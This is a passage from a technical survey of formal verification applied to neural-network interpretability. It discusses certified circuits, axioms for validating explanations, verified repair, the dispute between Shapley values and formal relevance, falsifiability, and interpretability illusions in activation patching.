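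The size of the region also matters. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed verification, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, when ε doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, certified circuits contained an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. A proof about a circuit that includes almost the whole network gives little information about which parts matter.

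The patching experiments had similar results. Of the circuits that the search found by setting outside parts to zero or to their averages, 33% to 63% were patching-robust. Certified circuits were about the same size, but finding one took between 3 and 90 minutes. On MNIST they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros, probably because values from a nearby image disturb the network less than zeros do. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept 65.6 of 72 filters, partly because the tolerance was much stricter than in the first experiment. For that network, the verifier ran out of time in 31% of the checks on uncertified circuits, and the percentages exclude those cases.

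For the three classifiers, the guarantee limits only how much the correct class's score can change. The scores of the other classes can change by any amount, so a circuit certified as faithful could still label an image differently from the full network. The tolerance in the first experiment was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB. Lowering only the correct class's score by 2 divides its odds against any other class by about 7, and lowering it by 5 divides them by about 150.

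On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that requires a circuit to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits shrank to 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for certified circuits, and 73% of the sampled circuits held over the region. How often sampling fails therefore depends heavily on the kind of agreement the researcher requires.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

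The full network always agrees with itself, so a faithful circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues define four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with the toy network of six parts from the first section. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", so two equal values cancel out. The parts are:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

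The network combines all six with ⊕. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. In this example, a circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
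| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel only if both are present, but removing both leaves {v₁}, which still works. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also works, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and it needs both parts, but it is twice as large as {v₁}.

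Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of the weakest kind of minimality and say it meets none of the stricter definitions. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one part changes the output, which makes the circuit locally minimal. The full network is a better example, because removing v₁ changes the output but removing v₆ doesn't.

Stronger kinds of minimality need more checks. For a network with n parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n checks. Trying to remove each part once takes n checks, and repeating this until no single removal succeeds can take about n²/2. Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest possible. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x always outputs x, so its last part is enough. But removing any one of the three parts changes the output, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three.

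The search gets stuck because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the toy network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. A test is *monotonic* if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. With a monotonic test, trying to remove each part once always produces a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic if it requires agreement for every input in Z and every replacement value from a region at least as large, provided that a further condition holds. The idea is that a part outside the circuit can take any value that the region produces, and the circuit has already passed with all of those values. Adding the part to the circuit restricts the part to some of them.

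The further condition is that whenever one input gives some parts their values and a second input gives other parts theirs, a third input in the region produces both sets of values at once. The clipping network doesn't meet this condition between −1 and 2, because no x turns the first neuron off and the second on. A network with two hidden layers doesn't meet it either, unless the second layer is constant over the region, because the first layer's values determine the second's. The MNIST network has two hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, although the test may still behave monotonically in practice.

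Monotonicity also lets the verifier search for the smallest faithful circuit without trying every combination of parts. A *blocking set* is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. With a monotonic test, the verifier can identify a blocking set by showing that the full network becomes unfaithful when the set is removed. Suppose {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. If the verifier certifies that {A, B} is faithful, no smaller circuit can be.

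This reasoning fails without monotonicity. Removing v₂ from the toy network changes its output, so v₂ would seem indispensable, but the circuit {v₁} is faithful without it.

On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks for each of 50 images. No circuit they found was smaller than the lower limit implied by the blocking sets, as monotonicity predicts. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search had already reached that limit.

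### Checking each step of an explanation

A certified circuit is a list of parts that doesn't include what each part computes. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) start instead from an explanation written as a program, with one step for each stage of the network. They require the program to match the network at every step as well as in its final answer.

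The network works with activations and the program with symbols, such as the clauses of a logical formula, so the researcher has to supply a translation from activations to symbols and another back. Palumbo and colleagues took this pair of translations from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing software by running a simplified version of a program. Under their definition, an explanation is valid with error rate ε if it meets four conditions, called axioms, at every step for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs.

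| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after step i, and the program's state after running its own first i steps |
| Component equivalence | The network's translated state after step i, and the result of running only the program's step i on the network's previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program carries out the first i steps |
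| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the program carries out only step i |

The first two axioms test whether the explanation correctly describes the network's internal states. The last two are a form of patching in which the replacement values come from the explanation.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" can be true. The actual formulas are longer, with ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the formula into a list of clauses. Then 34 of the 512 neurons in the second layer's MLP test the formula on particular true/false assignments to the variables. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

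They described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under any assignment on a short list. The detailed version uses small decision trees, so it can also express rules such as "true under this assignment and false under that one". The table gives upper 95% confidence limits on the error rates.

| Step | Wrong internal state | Changed output after replacement |
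|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Testing assignments, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Testing assignments, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple version describes the neurons less accurately but reproduces the network's outputs better, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the worse description. This is a good reason to test internal states directly, which most measures of faithfulness don't do.

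The translations can hide some of an explanation's faults, though. When a neuron is active in the program, the translation back into activations sets its value to 2, although the translation into the program counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, replacing the second step changed 24.9% of the answers for the detailed version and 13.5% for the simple one. The network evidently depends on how active the neurons are, which neither version describes.

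The second case study raises a similar problem. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, and Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained it in terms of waves. Palumbo and colleagues found no errors on the test set, which puts the error rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence. But the program's intermediate values are continuous, so they needed a rule for when two states count as equal. For the second step, they counted states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answers of both the network and the program. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the states never matched. The effect-based rule largely turns a check of the internal state into a check of the output, and they acknowledge that this rule limits what the first two axioms can validate.

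Testing the steps separately is not enough, because small errors can add up. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, the guaranteed upper limit on the total error reaches 100% after 100 steps. To show this effect, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses from the first step with random ones. The results of the later steps' component tests didn't change, but the error in the final answer after running all the steps in sequence rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

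These error rates are estimated from random inputs, so all four tests could miss a rare failure. The addition network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running them all would give exact error rates. For continuous inputs, a verifier could in principle prove that the axioms hold over a region, just as it certifies a circuit. The explanation and both translations would have to be in a form the verifier can handle.

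### Whether the network relies on the circuit

Certification shows that a circuit agrees with the network within a tolerance, over a region and under a stated kind of replacement. But a circuit can agree with a network without being the part the network depends on.

In the toy network, {v₁} is the smallest faithful circuit, and it is provably faithful on every input. Yet setting v₂ to zero in the intact network changes the output whenever x₁ is 1, because v₂ no longer cancels v₃. The circuit leaves out both, so it would mislead someone who wanted to predict the effect of damaging the network. Larger models may have the same ambiguity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites recent work arguing that several structurally different circuits can each be faithful for one task in a language model.

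After training, a modified network can also match the original without relying on the replacement parts. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters with short, easily verified programs. Further training then restored the network's performance on closing quotation marks and brackets. In one run, the modified network's outputs became almost identical to the original's, but it had learned to bypass the program. To prevent this, Somani changed the training so that the network performed badly whenever the program was switched off.

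For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani let training change only parameters that have no effect once the program is off, so training could not create a new route around the program. The resulting circuit for closing quotation marks has three connections. A solver proved that the circuit correctly chooses a single or double mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that removing any one connection causes errors. It also proved that small changes to the circuit's final activations never alter the choice. But Somani built this circuit after failing to verify circuits found in the trained model, and says that it need not be the original model's mechanism. For the very similar task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

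Other guarantees concern the stability of an explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the problem that a discovered circuit can depend strongly on which example images the researcher chose. Its method keeps only provably stable components, which made circuits up to 80% smaller and up to 56% more accurate. But a stable result can still be wrong, since a tool that always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable.

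Ladner and Althoff certify the accuracy of simplified stand-ins for a language model's activations as well as their stability, because a stand-in that always showed the same features would be stable but useless. In one layer of GPT-2, they retrained a stand-in to remain accurate when synonyms replace words, which lowered the certified error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest under such changes. A faithful stand-in should change when the model does, and they suspect that the model itself is part of the cause, because changing a single word to a synonym altered its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

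None of these proofs establishes that a person understands the circuit. A certified CIFAR-10 circuit is a list of about 19 filters, and the proof would hold even if nobody knew what any of them detected. Palumbo and colleagues require an explanation in a language that people can read, but they leave readability itself out of their axioms because it is subjective. One practical test would be to give people the explanation and ask them to predict what the network does after one of its parts is changed. A verifier or an exhaustive run could supply the correct answers.

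## What can a proven failure or a provably irrelevant input reveal about a tool?

A certified circuit comes with a proof, but most interpretability tools produce claims without one. A verifier can still test some of these claims. If a network violates a property and a tool identifies the parts responsible, the verifier can check whether changing those parts removes the failure. If some inputs provably have no effect on an answer, a tool that scores the importance of inputs should arguably give them a score of zero. Both tests depend on what it means for a part to be at fault or for an input to be unimportant.

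### Repairing the parts that a tool blames

A test based on a proven failure could work as follows:

1. A verifier finds a counterexample to the property.
2. The tool receives the network and the counterexample, and lists the parts responsible for the failure.
3. A repair program searches for new weights for those parts and leaves the rest of the network alone.
4. The verifier checks the property again over the whole input region, since a repair that works for one input can fail for others.
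5. The researcher repeats the repair with the same number of randomly chosen parts. If this works just as often, the tool's list was no better than chance.

Take a damaged version of the clipping network:

g(x) = u·ReLU(x) − v·ReLU(x − 1), with u = 1 and v = 0.5

The property is that the output never exceeds 1 for any input x between −1 and 2. The intact clipping network, with v = 1, has this property, but the damaged one does not, because g(2) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

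The output follows straight lines between x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2, so its highest value is the largest of 0, u and 2u − v. The property therefore holds exactly when u ≤ 1 and 2u − v ≤ 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy both conditions.

| Change | u | v | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Raise v to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower u to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
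| Lower u to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A tool could attribute the failure to either neuron and pass the test. The right answer depends on what the network was supposed to compute. If it was supposed to clip its input, v is wrong, but if it was supposed to clip its input and then halve the result, u is wrong. The network and the counterexample are the same in both cases, so analyzing the weights can't determine which neuron is wrong.

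A researcher can narrow the choice by adding properties. Suppose the output must also equal x whenever x is between 0 and 1. Then u must be 1, and the original limit requires v to be at least 1. A tool that attributed the failure to u alone would be provably wrong, because no value of u satisfies both properties while v stays at 0.5.

A successful repair is weaker evidence. Subtracting 0.5 from the damaged network's output would also bring it within the limit, although the lack of such a constant didn't cause the failure. Setting u and v to zero would work too, but would make the network useless. The test therefore needs to check that the repaired network keeps its useful behaviour, as well as that it satisfies the property that failed.

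### Methods that already repair and verify

*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) comes closest to this test. Its method, CARE, first verifies the property and stops if it holds. Otherwise, CARE estimates how much directly setting each hidden neuron's value affects the output. It selects the 10% of neurons with the largest effects and searches for changes to them using particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. It then verifies the modified network. To compare interpretability tools, a researcher could keep CARE's search and verifier but replace the neurons it selects with those each tool selects.

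*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) uses the counterexample to choose a neuron. Its method calculates how quickly the violation would change with each neuron's activation and picks the neuron with the largest rate. In the damaged clipping network, the output at x = 2 rises by 1 for each unit of ReLU(x) and falls by only 0.5 for each unit of ReLU(x − 1). The method would therefore pick ReLU(x), even though the damage was to the weight of ReLU(x − 1). The damage made ReLU(x − 1) look less important, and the same could happen whenever a failure comes from a part whose effect is too weak.

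*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses linear programming to find the smallest change to a chosen layer that corrects the network on a list of inputs. If changes are measured by their total size, the smallest correction to g at x = 2 lowers u by 0.25, since raising v alone would require a change of 0.5. So this method would also change the undamaged weight. It can also prove that no change to a layer will work, which is more useful for testing a tool. An unsuccessful search can't prove this because it may have missed a solution.

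This guarantee covers only the listed inputs. For example, u = 1.2 and v = 1.4 give an output of exactly 1 at x = 2 but 1.2 at x = 1. Verifying the whole region again would catch this.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) presents another method, which changes the parameters of small trained networks to make them meet a robustness property. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites many more, including NNrepair, which uses constraints, and Arachne, which uses search.

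These repair methods aim to make a network meet its specification, and a repair can do that without changing the part that was originally at fault. A benchmark for interpretability tools would need faults with known locations. Researchers could create them by damaging single parts of verified networks and stating enough properties to rule out other repairs. No published benchmark appears to compare interpretability tools on verified properties, although Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check circuits found by an ordinary search.

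### Inputs that cannot change an answer

*Feature attribution* tools score how important each input, or *feature*, was to a particular answer. Suppose a network f gives the answer f(v) on the input v. A set S of features is *sufficient* for that answer if

f(x) = f(v) for every x that agrees with v on all the features in S

A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient set an *abductive explanation*. A feature is *relevant* to the answer if it belongs to at least one such set, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none.

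A verifier can check whether a set of features is sufficient by holding those features fixed, letting the others take any value, and trying to prove that the answer never changes. Fixing more features can't undo sufficiency, so trying to free each feature once always leaves a minimal sufficient set. Proving that a feature is irrelevant takes more work, because the feature must be absent from every minimal sufficient set, though with ten binary features there are only 1,024 sets to check.

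For example, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes "x₁ or x₂" for binary inputs. On (1, 0), it outputs 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees this output whatever x₂ is, while fixing x₂ = 0 doesn't. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant, but only for this input. On (0, 0), both features are relevant, because changing either one changes the output.

### Why an irrelevant input can get a score

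Many attribution tools use *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. The method needs a *value function* V(S), which specifies how much a set S of players can achieve together. The popular tool SHAP treats input features as the players and sets V(S) to the network's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in V when that feature joins the set, taken over every order in which the features could join.

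If all four inputs to "x₁ or x₂" are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. For the input (1, 0), fixing x₁ = 1 raises the average to 1, fixing x₂ = 0 lowers it to 1/2, and fixing both gives 1.

| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3/8 | −1/8 |

So x₂ gets a Shapley value of −1/8 although it is provably irrelevant. The calculation is correct. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ is 0 lowers the chance of an output of 1 from 3/4 to 1/2, and the Shapley value includes this effect.

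### How often the two measures disagree

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue in a series of papers that Shapley values are misleading in such cases. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which gives 1,048,544 cases. The table ranks features by the size of their Shapley values, ignoring the sign.

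| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages for functions are higher partly because each function has 16 chances to produce a disagreement. Irrelevant features usually get a nonzero score, but rarely the highest one.

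One of the rare cases is a function that outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Fixing the other three features at 0 guarantees this output, and no smaller set of features does, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each. The value for x₁ is positive because knowing that x₁ is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8.

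Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for irrelevant features that ranked above relevant ones in more practical classifiers. They found such features for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs (16.8%) to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five classifiers built from public datasets, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of tested inputs.

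One case from the meningitis tree resembles "x₁ or x₂" on (1, 0). For some patients, petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) are enough for a positive answer. Another patient has no petechiae but gets a positive answer because of their age combined with either where they live or the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant to this answer but has a score of −0.143. Where the patient lives and the absence of vomiting are relevant, but each has a score of only 0.045.

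The ranking can even be completely reversed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a function that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant x₂ has a value of 1/4. They also give continuous functions with the same kind of reversal, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

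### Do Shapley values answer a different question?

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns which features guarantee an answer, while a Shapley value averages how much a feature changes the expected output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work connecting the two, in which each term in the Shapley calculation measures how much a feature adds to the sufficiency of one set. On this view, a feature can contribute to many partly sufficient sets without belonging to any minimal sufficient set.

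Huang and Marques-Silva considered this reply and rejected it. They doubt that Shapley values could be informative under any interpretation when the decisive feature gets zero and an irrelevant one gets the highest score. They also proved that a minimal set of changes that alters the output never includes an irrelevant feature. For example, on (1, 0), changing x₁ to 0 is enough to change the output of "x₁ or x₂", and changing x₂ contributes nothing.

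They also cite a 2010 claim by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, early supporters of using Shapley values to explain predictions, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. If "influence" means relevance to the answer, which is a natural reading, the example "x₁ or x₂" refutes the claim. It doesn't contradict the mathematical rule behind the claim, because that rule requires a zero only when adding the feature never changes V, and here adding x₂ can change V from 3/4 to 1/2.

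An input can be relevant even when changing it alone wouldn't change the output, which can also seem odd. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, discuss the function "if x₁ is 1, output x₂; otherwise, output x₃". On (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant because {x₁, x₂} is a minimal sufficient set, but its Shapley value is zero, which they count as a flaw. However, {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient, and changing x₁ alone leaves the output at 1, so someone who wanted to know whether x₁ made a difference here could reasonably accept the zero.

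Other researchers support parts of both positions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* advises against using these scores except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue that "unimportant" has several distinct meanings and that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods use the same one. By that standard, a score of −1/8 for x₂ shows that a reader would be wrong to interpret it as "x₂ helped to determine this answer", but it doesn't show that SHAP has failed at its own task.

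### Changing the value function

The critics now propose keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends abandoning existing versions of SHAP where rigorous explanations are essential, and offers a redefined score. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, V(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the answer and 0 otherwise. For "x₁ or x₂" on (1, 0), x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

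This value function assigns 0 to a set of features even if the set leads to the same answer on 999,999 of a million possible completions. A feature can also count as relevant because of a combination of inputs that would never occur in practice. This definition is reasonable for someone who needs a guarantee, but less so for someone who wants to know which features usually matter.

nuSHAP, a tool based on this approach, often ranks features differently from SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues compared their rankings on 11 datasets with a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong for the smaller datasets. Two different value functions should also produce different rankings, so low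 agreement alone doesn't show which tool is more useful.

### Scoring a tool against its own definition

Small networks permit a fairer test because researchers can calculate the exact values that a tool estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva tested SHAP this way on decision trees with six to ten binary features, for which exact Shapley values can be calculated efficiently. They gave SHAP evenly distributed sample data to match the assumptions of the exact calculation. SHAP ranked all the features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases (3.5%). In about 30% of cases, it ranked more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. These errors are a more direct criticism of SHAP than the disagreements over relevance, because the exact values use SHAP's own definition of importance.

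Formal relevance is the right standard for tools that claim to find sufficient sets. Anchors, for example, produces rules such as "if these features have these values, the answer will be the same". A verifier can test whether such a rule always holds. If the tool claims only that the rule holds 95% of the time, the researcher has to measure how often it fails.

Researchers can also use a feature that the network ignores on every input, which is a much stronger condition than irrelevance to one answer. Even then, a non-zero score isn't always a mistake. Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data. They are both 1 on this occasion, and half of the data has each value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to fill in missing features:

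- The *interventional* value function fills them in without regard to the known ones. This gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0.
- The *conditional* value function uses only values that occur together with the known ones. Knowing either feature then reveals the output, so each gets 1/4.

A proof that the network ignores x₂ would expose an error in a tool that claims to calculate interventional scores, but not in one that calculates conditional scores.

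Some benchmarks already include known correct attributions, although they don't appear to use verifiers. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds models from explicit formulas and derives the correct attributions relative to a baseline input. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses synthetic data with a calculable correct attribution for each example, and measures how much of a tool's total attribution goes to pure noise features. A trained classifier could learn to use some of those features, and a tool would then be right to give them some attribution. For small enough classifiers, a verifier could settle this by proving that the noise features never affect the output, or by finding an input where they do.

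## Can an interpretation be compatible with every result?

A score of 1/4 for an input that the network ignores is wrong under one definition of importance and right under another. If a tool's developers can choose the definition after seeing the proof, no proof can count against the tool. Critics similarly complain that an explanation of a mechanism is empty if someone can adjust it after every test until it fits.

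When a result contradicts an interpretation, a researcher can usually adjust several things to make them fit. Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron detects large numbers, but the neuron stays off when the input is 60. The researcher could redefine "large", switch to a score that tolerates more errors, or decide that the detector is really a direction shared by several neurons. Any of these changes might be a real improvement. But if such changes are always available, the explanation is *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no result could make the researcher give it up.

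### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition and too little on clear hypotheses that a test could refute. One of their main examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which many methods produced nearly the same maps before and after the researchers replaced all of a network's parameters with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no information about the network. People notice edges, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected what the network did.

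A second example is a neuron's "ideal image", the picture that activates it most strongly. Leavitt and Morcos cite the case of a neuron that responds to random static, but for which a program that calculates the ideal image may produce a plain grey square. They accept that "this neuron has an ideal image" is technically falsifiable, but almost any neuron would pass such a test.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim used to debug a model should identify a stable part of the model, predict the effect of changing it, and include clear criteria for success and failure. They think many current claims fall short.

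If a translation model's training data mentions only male doctors, and no other men, a neuron that responds to these sentences could represent either "doctor" or "male", and the data can't distinguish the two. The difference matters because a model that chooses a masculine word based on "doctor" is biased, while one that responds to a stated gender is not. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to test inputs outside the original data, such as a sentence about a male teacher.

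One remedy is to state the hypothesis before running the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to psychology, which adopted preregistration after many published findings turned out to be false positives. For a small network, a researcher could register the input domain, the parts, the replacement values, the score and at least one result that would refute the claim. Formal verification already enforces some of this, because a verifier can't run until someone has specified the input region and the condition to check.

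Proofs also remove one reason for preregistration. A researcher who tries 100 false explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, should expect about five to pass by luck. An explanation proved on the whole domain is correct no matter how many failed attempts came before it. But a researcher can still weaken a claim until it is provable. For example, it is true that the clipping network's output is at least −1, but we learn almost nothing about the network from that.

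### When single parts mislead

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that predict the next bracket in a correctly nested string, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The usual program for this task keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. An attention head that imitated the stack would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen heads that did so.

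Wen and colleagues prove that a network can solve the task without any such pattern, even with uniform attention. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Under further technical conditions, such a network can predict optimally at every length only if matched pairs cancel in the second layer.

For example, suppose a network has read "[()". Let "[" contribute a vector u, "(" contribute w, and ")" contribute −w. If we ignore the marker at the start of the text, uniform attention averages these vectors to u/3. Normalization removes the factor of 1/3, leaving u, which indicates that the next closing bracket must be "]". Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would see the same weight everywhere and learn nothing about brackets.

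Training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention usually didn't follow the stack. The researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured variation by adding up the squared differences between attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth, the variation fell to 0.24, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the design.

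A second theorem concerns weights. If a transformer with random weights is sufficiently wide and four times as deep as a target network, then with high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can make it closely approximate the target. This process allows so much freedom that two networks with different functions can end up with identical values in any one chosen matrix, so inspecting that matrix alone could not distinguish them. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce them. Wen and colleagues also say that their results don't contradict work on whole circuits.

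Their first theorem suggests a better way to score a tool. Every optimal network in the class has the cancellation, although attention patterns differ between good solutions. A benchmark could therefore test whether a tool finds the cancellation and mark down any claim that a solution must imitate the stack. The tester would first have to measure the cancellation in each trained network, because training achieves it only approximately. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, networks with less exact cancellation tended to be less accurate, and adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy.

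### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Interventions avoid some of the problems of looking at one part in isolation, but they can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example copies an input x to the output through three hidden units:

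h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Unit h₁ varies with x but can't affect the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows what happens if we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
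| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and moving along the mixed direction also changes h₂. On this evidence, the mixed direction looks as good as h₃.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2, using the task in which the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, once inside an MLP and once in the residual stream. The MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. The researchers removed the part of each direction that had no effect on the next step and patched again. If the network used the direction, removing that part should have made little difference.

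| Direction | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed | Preference removed, without the ineffective part | Answers changed, without the ineffective part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| In the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, as we would expect from the mixed direction in the toy network, while the residual stream direction kept most of its own. Patching the whole MLP changed no answers.

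Several developers of distributed alignment search disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They got similar scores, with 4% of answers changed in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. But they regard 4% as a failure to find anything, so they see no convincing explanation to call an illusion. They also show that the preference score can mislead, because lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the score by arguing that several parts of a model often push towards the same answer, so three parts that each removed half of the preference could together change the answer.

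The reply makes a good point about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to support the rule "give the other prompt's answer", which is hardly an explanation. A fair test would use facts the direction wasn't trained on.

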